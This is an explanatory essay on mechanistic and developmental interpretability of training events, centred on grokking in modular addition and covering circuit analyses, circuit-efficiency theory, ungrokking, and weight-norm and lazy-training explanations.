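A hypothetical small transformer reads three names in random order, one of them preceded by a star, and has to output the starred name. Its loss stays near 1.10 nats until step 4,000, which is the loss from guessing evenly among three names (ln 3). By step 4,400 the loss has fallen to 0.10, so the model gives the right name a probability of about 0.9. At the final checkpoint, researchers find a circuit of two attention heads. A tagging head in the first layer marks whichever name follows the star. A reading head in the second layer attends to the tagged name and copies it to the output. Ablating either head raises the loss back to about 1.10.

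This is a good constitutive explanation of the final checkpoint, but it isn't enough to establish even what changed during the event. Earlier checkpoints might show either that the tagging head was ready by step 3,000 and the reading head grew to full strength between steps 4,000 and 4,400, or that both heads were complete by step 2,000 and another component cancelled their output until step 4,000. The final checkpoint could look the same in both cases.

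Suppose the reading head did form late. It formed because copying the tagged name lowers the loss, so the optimiser kept strengthening it. If the researchers put the star in front of a name chosen at random, then, the head should not form. It formed late because the tags it reads took 3,000 steps to appear. If the researchers supplied tags from the beginning, the drop should come about 3,000 steps earlier.

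A long delay could still have ended in a slow decline, so the speed needs its own explanation. Let a be how strongly the reading head attends to the tagged name, and b how strongly it copies what it attends to. Neither is any use without the other, so the head's contribution to the right answer is roughly a × b. While the contribution is small, the loss falls in proportion to it, and gradient descent (adjusting each weight in the direction that lowers the loss) gives

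change in a per step ∝ b, and change in b per step ∝ a.

If a and b start out equal, both grow exponentially. Say they are 1/128 at step 3,000 and double every 200 steps until they reach full strength, which is 1:

| Step | a and b | Contribution a × b |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1/128 | 0.00006 |
| 3,800 | 1/8 | 0.016 |
| 4,000 | 1/4 | 0.063 |
| 4,200 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 4,400 | 1 | 1 |

About 94 per cent of the growth comes in the last 400 steps, although nothing special happened at step 4,000. In a real network the growth would level off as the loss approached its minimum. The timing of the event can also change without its speed changing. Halving the starting values, for example, would only postpone the event by 200 steps, whereas a shorter doubling time would make it both earlier and faster.

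None of this explains why the network used tags. It could have located the star, passed on its position, and copied the name from the next position. That procedure gives the same answers on three-name lists, though it might fail on longer ones, where the position numbers are unfamiliar. If 45 out of 50 seeds led to tags and five to positions, the data alone could not explain which procedure a run learned, because all 50 runs had the same task. The explanation would have to include the initial weights or the order of the examples, and perhaps a general tendency of training to favour one kind of solution, which a whole-network explanation could describe.

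### Definitions of "mechanistic"

Researchers who study network internals usually call their field mechanistic interpretability, but they do not agree on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to set the study of circuits apart from methods that highlight the most influential pixels in an image. They distinguish four current uses:

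- a narrow technical use, for finding causal mechanisms that explain how a network turns its input into its output, at the level of its intermediate representations
- a broad technical use, for any description of a network's internals
- a narrow cultural use, for work by one particular research community
- a broad cultural use, for all research on interpreting AI models.

The cultural uses of "mechanistic" classify people and fields, so they do not determine whether an explanation of a training event is mechanistic. The broad technical use covers learning but is too permissive. It would include a plot of one head's weights over time even if the head had no effect on anything. The narrow technical use requires causal evidence, but only about how a network turns its input into its output, which does not involve the optimiser's updates. It would therefore exclude an account of how one checkpoint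 turned into the next, even though an analysis of any single checkpoint could qualify.

The underlying idea is broader than the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a causal mechanism as a function that transforms some variables into others in a lawlike way. A training step fits this description because it takes the current weights and a batch of examples and produces new weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions. An explanation must be model-level, which means it concerns the neural network and not the larger software system around it. It must be ontic, referring to real entities and not just to convenient fictions. It must also be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain from cause to effect, and falsifiable.

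An explanation of learning could satisfy all four conditions, for example an account of how successive updates built the reading head in the invented example. The difficulty is with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a good explanation, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's actual activations. This measures how well the explanation fits one set of weights, so it can't be used to score a claim about why the weights changed.

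Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss one explanation of learning, the 2023 account of grokking by Varma and colleagues. It relies on "circuit efficiency", which is roughly how strongly a circuit can favour the right answer for a given size of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation can be seen as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised metric. This judgement seems too hasty. If researchers can measure a circuit's efficiency and show that changing it changes the outcome of training, efficiency has much the same standing as temperature, which is also not a component of anything. But the objection holds if efficiency only summarises a result they already knew.

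Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* contains the most restrictive proposal for what counts as a mechanistic explanation. They want researchers to uncover the functional organisation of trained systems, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter for what the system does. Researchers would break a capacity down into simpler functions, locate each function in the network, and test the result by experiment, as biologists do with organisms. Kästner and Crook discuss training only as the process by which components acquire their roles. To explain a training event, researchers would need to apply these methods at several checkpoints and give a causal account of what happened between them.

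Others deal with the problem by giving the study of learning its own name. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) assigns the study of the final model's weights and activations to mechanistic interpretability, and the study of how its algorithms form to developmental interpretability. This division could suggest that an account of development is not mechanistic, which does not follow from Machamer and colleagues' definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about separating mechanistic from behavioural research. Researchers need behavioural studies to establish what there is to explain, and patterns of error can narrow down which mechanisms are possible. In the invented example, a test on longer lists would be an easy first check on whether the network used tags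 or positions.

### The argument from development

Some researchers go further and argue that even a finished network makes sense only in light of its training. Naomi Saphra set out the case in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), which criticises methods that examine only a model's final state. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports Saphra's adaptation of a famous line about biology and evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." (Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent that uses one batch of examples at a time.) In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

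1. Training leaves structures in a network that the network no longer uses or never used.
2. The final checkpoint does not reliably distinguish these structures from the ones the network depends on.
3. The history of training does distinguish them.
4. Therefore, nobody can understand a structure in a network without studying how it developed.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Biderman and colleagues describe selective neurons, which respond to only one class of input. These neurons looked like a promising way to interpret networks until researchers found that they damage performance. Later work explained them as a remnant of early training, comparable to the human tailbone.

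The second premise is plausible if we only observe the final network. Ablation seems an obvious answer to it, but Saphra argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that ablation can mislead in both directions. A leftover head may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does harm, even though the network no longer relies on what the head computes. Conversely, the final network may not need a structure that was necessary for reaching its solution, as webbing may have served for gliding before an animal could develop wings. The first possibility is a reason to choose replacement values carefully and run several kinds of test, but it doesn't show that every test on a finished network must fail.

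Saphra supports the third premise with an experiment, conducted with Angelica Chen and colleagues, on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's heads attend along grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its object. Across 25 finished models with different seeds, the strength of this pattern did not correlate significantly with loss or with scores on a grammar test. During training, however, the pattern appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, together with a steep drop in loss, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. Scores stayed poor throughout when the researchers changed training to suppress the pattern, while encouraging it made both the pattern and the jump in scores come earlier.

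The experiment is strong evidence for the etiological claim that the pattern helped BERT acquire grammar. It is much weaker evidence for the constitutive claim that a trained BERT still uses the pattern, because showing that a structure mattered during training doesn't show what it does afterwards.

The main reply to the argument is that a network's history cannot be part of how it computes. Two networks with identical weights perform the same computation on every input, even if one was trained in the usual way and the other had its weights typed in. Researchers have come close to building such a pair. Kästner and Crook describe work on a circuit that detects curves, with about 50,000 weights spread over five early layers of an image classifier. After working out the circuit's algorithm, one of the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to test images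 much as the original did.

A component's function can be defined without reference to its history. Machamer and colleagues identify it with the component's contribution to a mechanism, which researchers can establish at a single checkpoint. But calling a head "vestigial" is a claim about its past, so it requires evidence about that past.

The reply refutes the strong conclusion, which Saphra does not insist on. In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra accepts that some simple claims, such as which properties make a neuron activate, need no training history. Saphra also accepts that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of a model's development. Still, history is often useful evidence about a finished network, even though it is not part of the network's computation. Biderman and colleagues add that an explanation of the training process can apply to every model the process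 produces, while an explanation of one finished model covers only one set of weights.

The dispute matters less for training events than it first appears, because a checkpoint can supply at most one half of the comparison that shows what changed inside the network. The other four questions concern the past, whoever is right in the dispute. Studying only finished networks can mislead researchers about why a network reached one solution and not another. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers from many seeds and found that they fell into distinct clusters, which generalised in different ways. The finished models did not show whether the clusters were separate solutions or whether one consisted of slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training went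 on, so runs could get stuck, though some crossed over to the better cluster.

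## Grokking explained by circuits

Addition modulo 113 is a good test case for the five questions, because researchers know in detail what the trained network computes. In two explanations of grokking from 2023, a network first memorises its training pairs and later replaces the memorised answers with a general rule. Nanda and colleagues analysed a network's internals, identified the rule and traced its development through training. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why training should favour the rule when the memorised answers already fit the data, and used their answer to predict training events that nobody had reported.

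### Addition as rotation

The rule treats each number a from 0 to P − 1 as an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the sequence goes round the circle before it returns to its start. Adding b means rotating by a further wb. The wrap-round needs no separate step, since a full turn leads back to the same point.

A transformer can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and the calculation has three steps:

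1. The embedding, a table that gives each token its initial list of numbers, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the logit
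   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For prime P, the logit reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the correct answer always has the highest logit.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants and the logit is a weighted sum. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. An attention head can do this, since its output is an attention weight multiplied by the content it copies. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the attention weights were waves in a and b. Two of the four heads produced the necessary products at one frequency each, and the other two mainly amplified the waves from the embedding. The MLP neurons completed step 2.

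Take P = 5, a = 2, b = 4 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. The number 2 is at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine 0.59, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. Step 2 gives

cosine of the total = (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31
sine of the total = (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95

which is the point at 72 degrees, where the number 1 sits. Step 3 then gives these logits:

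| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(6 − c)/5) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The highest logit is for 1, the correct answer, because 6 modulo 5 is 1. These logits give that answer a probability of only 0.43. Multiplying them all by ten raises the probability to 0.998, but a network needs larger weights to produce larger logits. The second explanation depends on this need for larger weights.

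With P = 113, a single frequency hardly separates the right answer from its closest rival. That rival's logit is cos(2π/113), or 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses, because a different frequency only changes which wrong answer comes closest. The lead shrinks from 0.69 to about 0.0015, so the logits would have to be some 450 times larger to give the same confidence as in the small example. The network avoids this by adding up waves of several frequencies. Their peaks coincide at the right answer, but their near misses fall in different places:

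| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

On its own, the frequency k = 14 barely distinguishes the right answer from the answers 8 and 16 places away. Adding k = 35 rules out the answer 8 places away, and adding k = 52 lowers the score of the answer 16 places away.

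### Testing the algorithm by ablation

Nanda and colleagues' main network had 512 MLP neurons and trained on about 3,830 pairs for 40,000 epochs. The trained embedding put substantial weight on only six of the 56 distinct frequencies for P = 113. The later layers made significant use of five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are the network's key frequencies. Networks trained from the other four seeds had three or four key frequencies each, and these differed between seeds.

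The fit was close throughout the network. A sum of five waves, one for each key frequency, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits (113 candidate answers for each of 12,769 pairs). In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance. To test whether the network relies on the waves, the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation:

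| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the key waves | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Without them, the network did worse than guessing evenly, which would give a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. Removing everything except the key frequencies improved its predictions, so the other parts of the logits were mostly noise. In the other four seeds, removing the key frequencies also raised the loss, to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered it.

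This result is unusually clean for circuit research because the same few waves are both necessary and close to sufficient. The tests give stronger evidence about what the MLP layer passes to the output than about how the attention heads and neurons multiply the waves. This section leaves aside whether the description is right in every detail and whether other architectures use a different algorithm, since both questions concern the network after training.

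### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two progress measures and calculated them at earlier checkpoints to find out when the rule appeared. For both measures, they first wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss measures the loss after deleting everything except a constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It falls when the rule alone is enough to produce correct answers. Excluded loss measures the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the waves, so deleting a few should have little effect on them. A rise in excluded loss therefore means the network has begun to rely on the rule even for pairs it had already memorised.

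The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss hardly moved because the network was replacing memorisation with the rule, and both gave the right answers on the training data. On unseen pairs, the memorised component still contributed large, wrong logits that outweighed the rule's. Test loss dropped only once weight decay had removed most of that component. On this account, the sudden improvement in grokking comes mainly from the end of this interference, after the rule had been growing for about 8,000 epochs.

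In Nanda and colleagues' curves, restricted loss bends when grokking starts and continues to fall during cleanup. This suggests that the rule was still improving while the memorised component disappeared. Both changes probably contributed to the jump, although Nanda and colleagues say that the network learned the rule before it.

Part of the evidence that weight decay drives the process is that the sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. A comparison run provides stronger evidence. The network trained without weight decay never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the rule never formed. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay. At two of the three dropout rates the researchers tried, all three seeds grokked. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never led to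 grokking.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Nanda and colleagues defined restricted and excluded loss using the key frequencies in the network's final weights, then applied both measures to earlier checkpoints. A different random seed would have produced different key frequencies. Neither measure, as defined, could have been calculated during the run at epoch 5,000.

Working backwards from the trained network also makes progress easier to find, because almost any path from random weights to that network will look like progress if measured by resemblance to the end point. Restricted loss is a more demanding test because it measures whether the partly built rule already gives useful answers. This loss could have stayed high until the last moment, but it fell earlier.

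The researchers mention a variant that doesn't require the list of frequencies. It calculates excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, which produces broadly similar curves. An observer could use it during training, but only if they already knew from another network that the solution consists of waves.

Neither version predicts when the jump will happen. With all five random seeds, the network finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. Nanda and colleagues could see that the network was making progress, but they acknowledge that they have no notion of a critical point that would let them predict the transition.

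In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) argue for hidden progress without relying on hindsight. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and measured the Fourier fraction, which is the share of the variation in the hidden layer's activity that depends only on the sum a + b. This measure follows from the definition of the task and requires no knowledge of the final weights. They also chose which part of training to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before running the 20 networks they report.

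In that window, every network answered all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The researchers also fitted a separate set of output weights to the hidden layer, using only the training pairs. With these weights, accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90 per cent more than 3,000 updates earlier than with the network's own output weights. The hidden layer therefore contained the information needed to answer unseen pairs long before the network's own output was accurate on them, much as in the circuit-formation phase.

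Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that such hidden progress is possible. Their proof uses specially constructed starting weights and an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The agreement with the transformer results is encouraging, although these conditions favour hidden progress.

### Circuit efficiency

Over the three phases, the network shifts from using memorised answers to using a rule. The phases don't explain why this happens when the memorised answers already give 100 per cent training accuracy.

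Varma and colleagues start from the fact that perfect accuracy does not end training. Once every answer is right, multiplying all the logits by the same factor makes the network more confident and lowers the loss further, as in the example with P = 5. Weight decay pushes the other way. Training with weight decay therefore minimises a total,

training loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α is the strength of the decay. Suppose that two circuits both answer every training pair correctly. The network can get the same logits from either one, so the total is lower if it gets more of them from the circuit that needs smaller weights. A circuit's efficiency is how large its logits are for a given parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

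To work out how strongly training should favour the more efficient circuit, Varma and colleagues model each circuit as having an adjustable strength s. At strength 1, all circuits produce equally large logits, and circuit i needs norm Pᵢ to do so. At strength s it needs s^(1/κ) × Pᵢ, where κ roughly reflects the depth of the network. If the circuits give identical logits on the training pairs and κ is less than 2, the total is lowest when

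s ∝ Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

For κ = 1.2, the exponent is −3, so a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm of the generalising circuit ends up one eighth as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes over completely.

Efficiency accounts for where training ends up, but grokking also requires a delay. Varma and colleagues therefore list three ingredients:

1. The task allows both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that do well on the training data, and only the generalising one works on new data.
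2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalising circuit is slower to learn.

They tested the three ingredients in a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers. Each table's strength was the product of two adjustable numbers, as in the invented example of the starred names, where this produced a late, steep rise. Small starting values made the generalising table slow to learn. With all three ingredients, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell straight away.

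The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce a grokking curve. It does not explain why a real generalising circuit is slow to learn, because the researchers chose starting values that made the simulated one slow.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues justify the second ingredient, that the generalising circuit is more efficient, by considering what happens when the training set grows. A circuit that implements the rule already answers a new example correctly, so it needs no extra weight. A memorising circuit will usually get the new example wrong and has to grow to fit it. As the dataset expands, memorising therefore becomes less efficient, while the efficiency of the rule stays the same.

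For a handful of examples, memorising is presumably cheaper than building a general rule. Somewhere in between, the two are equally efficient, and Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. A simple version of the argument shows what determines it. Suppose that each memorised example adds m to the sum of squared weights needed for logits of a given size, while the rule costs a fixed amount G. Memorising D examples costs mD, and the costs are equal when

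mD = G, so D_crit = G/m.

The argument requires only that the penalty for memorising rise with the number of examples, not that it rise linearly. With more than D_crit examples, training should eventually favour the rule, and with fewer it should favour memorising. The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies both penalties, so it cancels out of the formula. Stronger decay may make the switch between circuits happen earlier, but it should not change which circuit training favours.

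Nanda and colleagues sketched a similar crossing argument in an appendix. Ootani describes the critical dataset size as the mechanistic counterpart of a data coverage threshold measured in the much smaller addition network. The threshold varies between tasks. With P = 401, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 per cent of the table memorised those pairs and never generalised, while networks trained on 20 per cent generalised immediately. Ten per cent of that table is about 16,000 pairs, more than the whole table for P = 113, so either the critical size rises steeply with P or the runs that never generalised were too short.

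### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues drew four predictions from the theory and tested them mainly on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113.

They first measured efficiency. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule and so can only be memorised. They trained others on large datasets to make them rely almost entirely on the rule, and checked that more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits came from waves in a + b − c. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed about the same norm throughout. The averages matched the theory, but results varied a good deal between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Random answers may also overstate the norm needed for memorising, because a network that memorises real sums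 can store one answer for both a + b and b + a, which it can't do when the answers are random.

The next two predictions concern what Varma and colleagues named ungrokking. If a network has already learned the rule and training continues on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient, so the network should go back to memorising and lose its accuracy on unseen pairs. According to the theory, this loss should set in sharply around the critical size, and its extent should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

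Both predictions held. The researchers trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table, then continued training them on small subsets of it. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, although the networks still answered the remaining training pairs correctly. The curves for different strengths of weight decay overlapped almost perfectly. Networks also ungrokked on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and combinations of permutations, and in most of them the transition did not depend on weight decay.

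This is the best evidence for the theory. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. The prediction about weight decay could also well have failed. If decay wore away whatever the current data did not reinforce, stronger decay should have caused more forgetting.

The fourth prediction was that a network trained on roughly the critical number of examples might show semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one of them settled at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. (*When Data Falls Short* (2025) associates semi-grokking with training below the critical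 size, but these runs used slightly more data than the estimated threshold, in the hope that some seeds would have two evenly matched circuits.)

Semi-grokking supports the theory less than ungrokking does. The researchers point out that the theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking, since training near the threshold could also have selected a single circuit, as in the model with κ of 2 or more. If none of the 200 runs had stopped halfway, that would not have refuted the theory.

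The two kinds of experiment also give different thresholds. One semi-grokking run reached a test accuracy of about 70 per cent with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had first learned the full table ended at a similar accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical dataset size is too simple, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the optimiser finds.

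### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that the theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues say this makes their explanation incomplete but not wrong. They suggest that something else in training, such as a tendency of gradient descent towards simpler solutions, also favours efficient circuits. The speed of the switch to these circuits would then depend on the combined strength of this tendency and weight decay. Grokking would become slower as weight decay decreased, but would still occur without it.

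The reply is reasonable, but Varma and colleagues did not test it. An obvious test would be to look for ungrokking in networks trained without weight decay. If test accuracy still collapsed at a similar dataset size, the case for a second pressure towards efficiency would be much stronger. Without such evidence, the theory applies mainly to training with weight decay, and explanations based on the optimiser or the overall size of the weights remain serious alternatives when there is no weight decay.

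Nanda and colleagues had already reported that their networks for addition modulo 53 never generalised at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. They supposed that the networks could memorise the smaller table with relatively small weights, so training needed stronger decay to favour the rule. This conflicts with Varma and colleagues' theory, which implies that stronger decay cannot change which circuit training favours. On their theory, stronger decay could only have sped up a switch to the rule that would have happened anyway, so the original runs were too short. Longer runs at the original strength could help to decide between the two explanations.

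### The five questions again

The two accounts are good at different things:

| Question | Nanda and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed inside? | Well answered: waves at a few frequencies, confirmed by ablation | Only in outline: a generalising circuit replaced a memorising one |
| Why did it change at all? | Partly: the change depends on weight decay or a substitute | Well answered when there is weight decay: the rule is more efficient |
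| Why then? | Not answered | Partly: dataset size decides whether it happens, but not the date |
| Why so fast? | Partly: the components of a circuit may reinforce one another | Partly: no circuits of intermediate efficiency lie between the two |
| Why this solution and not another? | Identifies the solution without explaining it | Explains why a rule beats memorising, but not why this rule |

Neither account can predict when the jump will happen. Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit is slow to learn, but they leave open why, and also why the delay grows extremely steeply as the dataset shrinks. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, took embeddings from networks that had already grokked one operation, froze them, and trained the rest of a new network around them. With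 embeddings from addition or subtraction, networks grokked both of those operations sooner, but the same embeddings hindered multiplication. Building the waves in the embedding therefore seems to account for some of the delay. But freezing the embedding also leaves the network fewer weights to memorise with, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the waves.

Test accuracy rises quickly partly because many unseen pairs can change from wrong to right at once when the rule's contribution outweighs the memorised component's. But test loss also drops suddenly. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the components of the rule reinforce one another, as attending and copying did in the example of the starred names.

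Later work has made more progress on why networks arrive at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent modular addition with waves does not mean that training must discover them. It tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data, through the largest terms in the gradient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses which frequency each neuron ends up with. In the two-layer networks it analyses, every neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, which then compete. The frequency with the best combination of a large initial size and a small mismatch between the phases of the neuron's input and output weights wins, because it grows exponentially faster than the rest.

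If this carries over to transformers, it would explain why different seeds end up with different key frequencies. It would also let researchers predict from the initial weights which frequencies are likely to win, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed the final weights to identify them. The competition alone does not produce delayed generalisation, and He and colleagues studied it mostly in networks trained on the full table, with no unseen pairs. When they held pairs back, they found memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, during which weight decay removed the leftover noise. This resembles the earlier account of circuit formation and cleanup.

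The theory of circuit efficiency hardly uses any of this detail. Varma and colleagues needed the waves to check that their generalising networks contained little else, and to make some supplementary measurements of each circuit's strength. They measured the memorising circuit as whatever remained after subtracting the waves, since nobody had worked out how that circuit worked. The derivation of the critical dataset size doesn't involve frequencies, and anyone can observe ungrokking from training and test accuracy alone. The predictions would have been the same if the network had used a completely different compact rule.

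The efficiency theory's generality is an advantage, because the details of the circuit change from task to task. Furuta and colleagues found that subtraction uses an embedding similar to the one for addition but a different output stage, that multiplication uses all the frequencies about equally, and that some of the more complicated polynomials show no clear pattern. A theory that depended on the five waves in Nanda and colleagues' main network could not have predicted ungrokking on the task of combining permutations. The efficiency theory still requires a distinct generalising circuit that grows slowly while the training score is already good, and "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" cites the analysis of the waves as evidence that modular addition has one.

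## Explanations from optimisation and the whole network

Other explanations of training events track a quantity calculated from all the weights together, or from how the optimiser changes them, without referring to circuits.

### The size of the weights

The simplest such quantity is the weight norm, the norm of all the network's parameters. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured how training and test loss depend on it. They held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after every step, trained until the training loss stopped falling, and repeated this for many values. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest around an intermediate norm, w_c, and rose on either side.

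A network that starts above w_c can therefore fit its training data at a norm where test loss is high. The training gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay does most of the remaining work. If decay shrinks the norm from w₀ at a rate γ, the norm reaches w_c after

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving weight decay should double the delay before a network generalises, and in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues also changed the weight norm directly. They induced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 training images. In the transformer, they largely eliminated grokking by holding the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value.

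The formula predicts the length of the delay less well. With the transformer's settings, uninterrupted decay would shrink the weights by 0.1 per cent per step. Over the 8,000 steps that circuit formation took in Nanda and colleagues' main run, the weights would become about 3,000 times smaller, far too small for confident answers. The training loss must therefore counteract this decay for much of the plateau. Liu and colleagues allow for this in a fuller model. In it, the norm falls until training loss begins to rise, and the network then drifts along that boundary while its representation of the numbers improves. Part of the delay in this model is the time needed to find a better representation, which the norm doesn't measure.

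*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic formula and reports good agreement across 293 runs. A later paper from the same group, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested whether a network has to reach a particular norm at all. Left alone, their small networks for addition modulo 59 generalised at norms between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the table. This looks like a threshold. But when the researchers held the norm above or below the usual value throughout training, the networks still generalised. The time they took was proportional to

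e^(7.5ρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one. Holding the norm 10 per cent higher roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because the optimiser soon restored the norm.

This is good evidence that the norm influences when generalisation comes. It also undermines the idea that the delay is just the time the norm takes to shrink to w_c, since a network whose norm never changes must still be developing in some other way. Truong and colleagues saw the embedding concentrate on a few waves during the same period, but did not intervene on them. The norm's influence also changed in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales activations and thereby separates the size of the weights from the size of the outputs.

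### Fitting first and learning features later

A falling norm cannot be the general cause of grokking, because some networks grok while their norm is rising. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from modular arithmetic without weight decay. In a network trained with strong weight decay on addition modulo 23, He and colleagues also found that the test loss dropped sharply while the norm was still growing.

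Kumar and colleagues look instead at whether the network changes its features. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output on an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Training is lazy while this approximation holds. The sensitivities act as fixed, random features, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, or feature learning, the sensitivities themselves change. On this account, grokking occurs when a network fits its training data lazily and learns useful features afterwards.

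The researchers controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights alter the output enough to fit the data, so the features have hardly changed by the time the training loss is low. This separates the effect of laziness from that of the weight norm, because the starting weights stay the same size. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α alone also eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights make training lazy too, which may be why Liu and colleagues could induce grokking with them.

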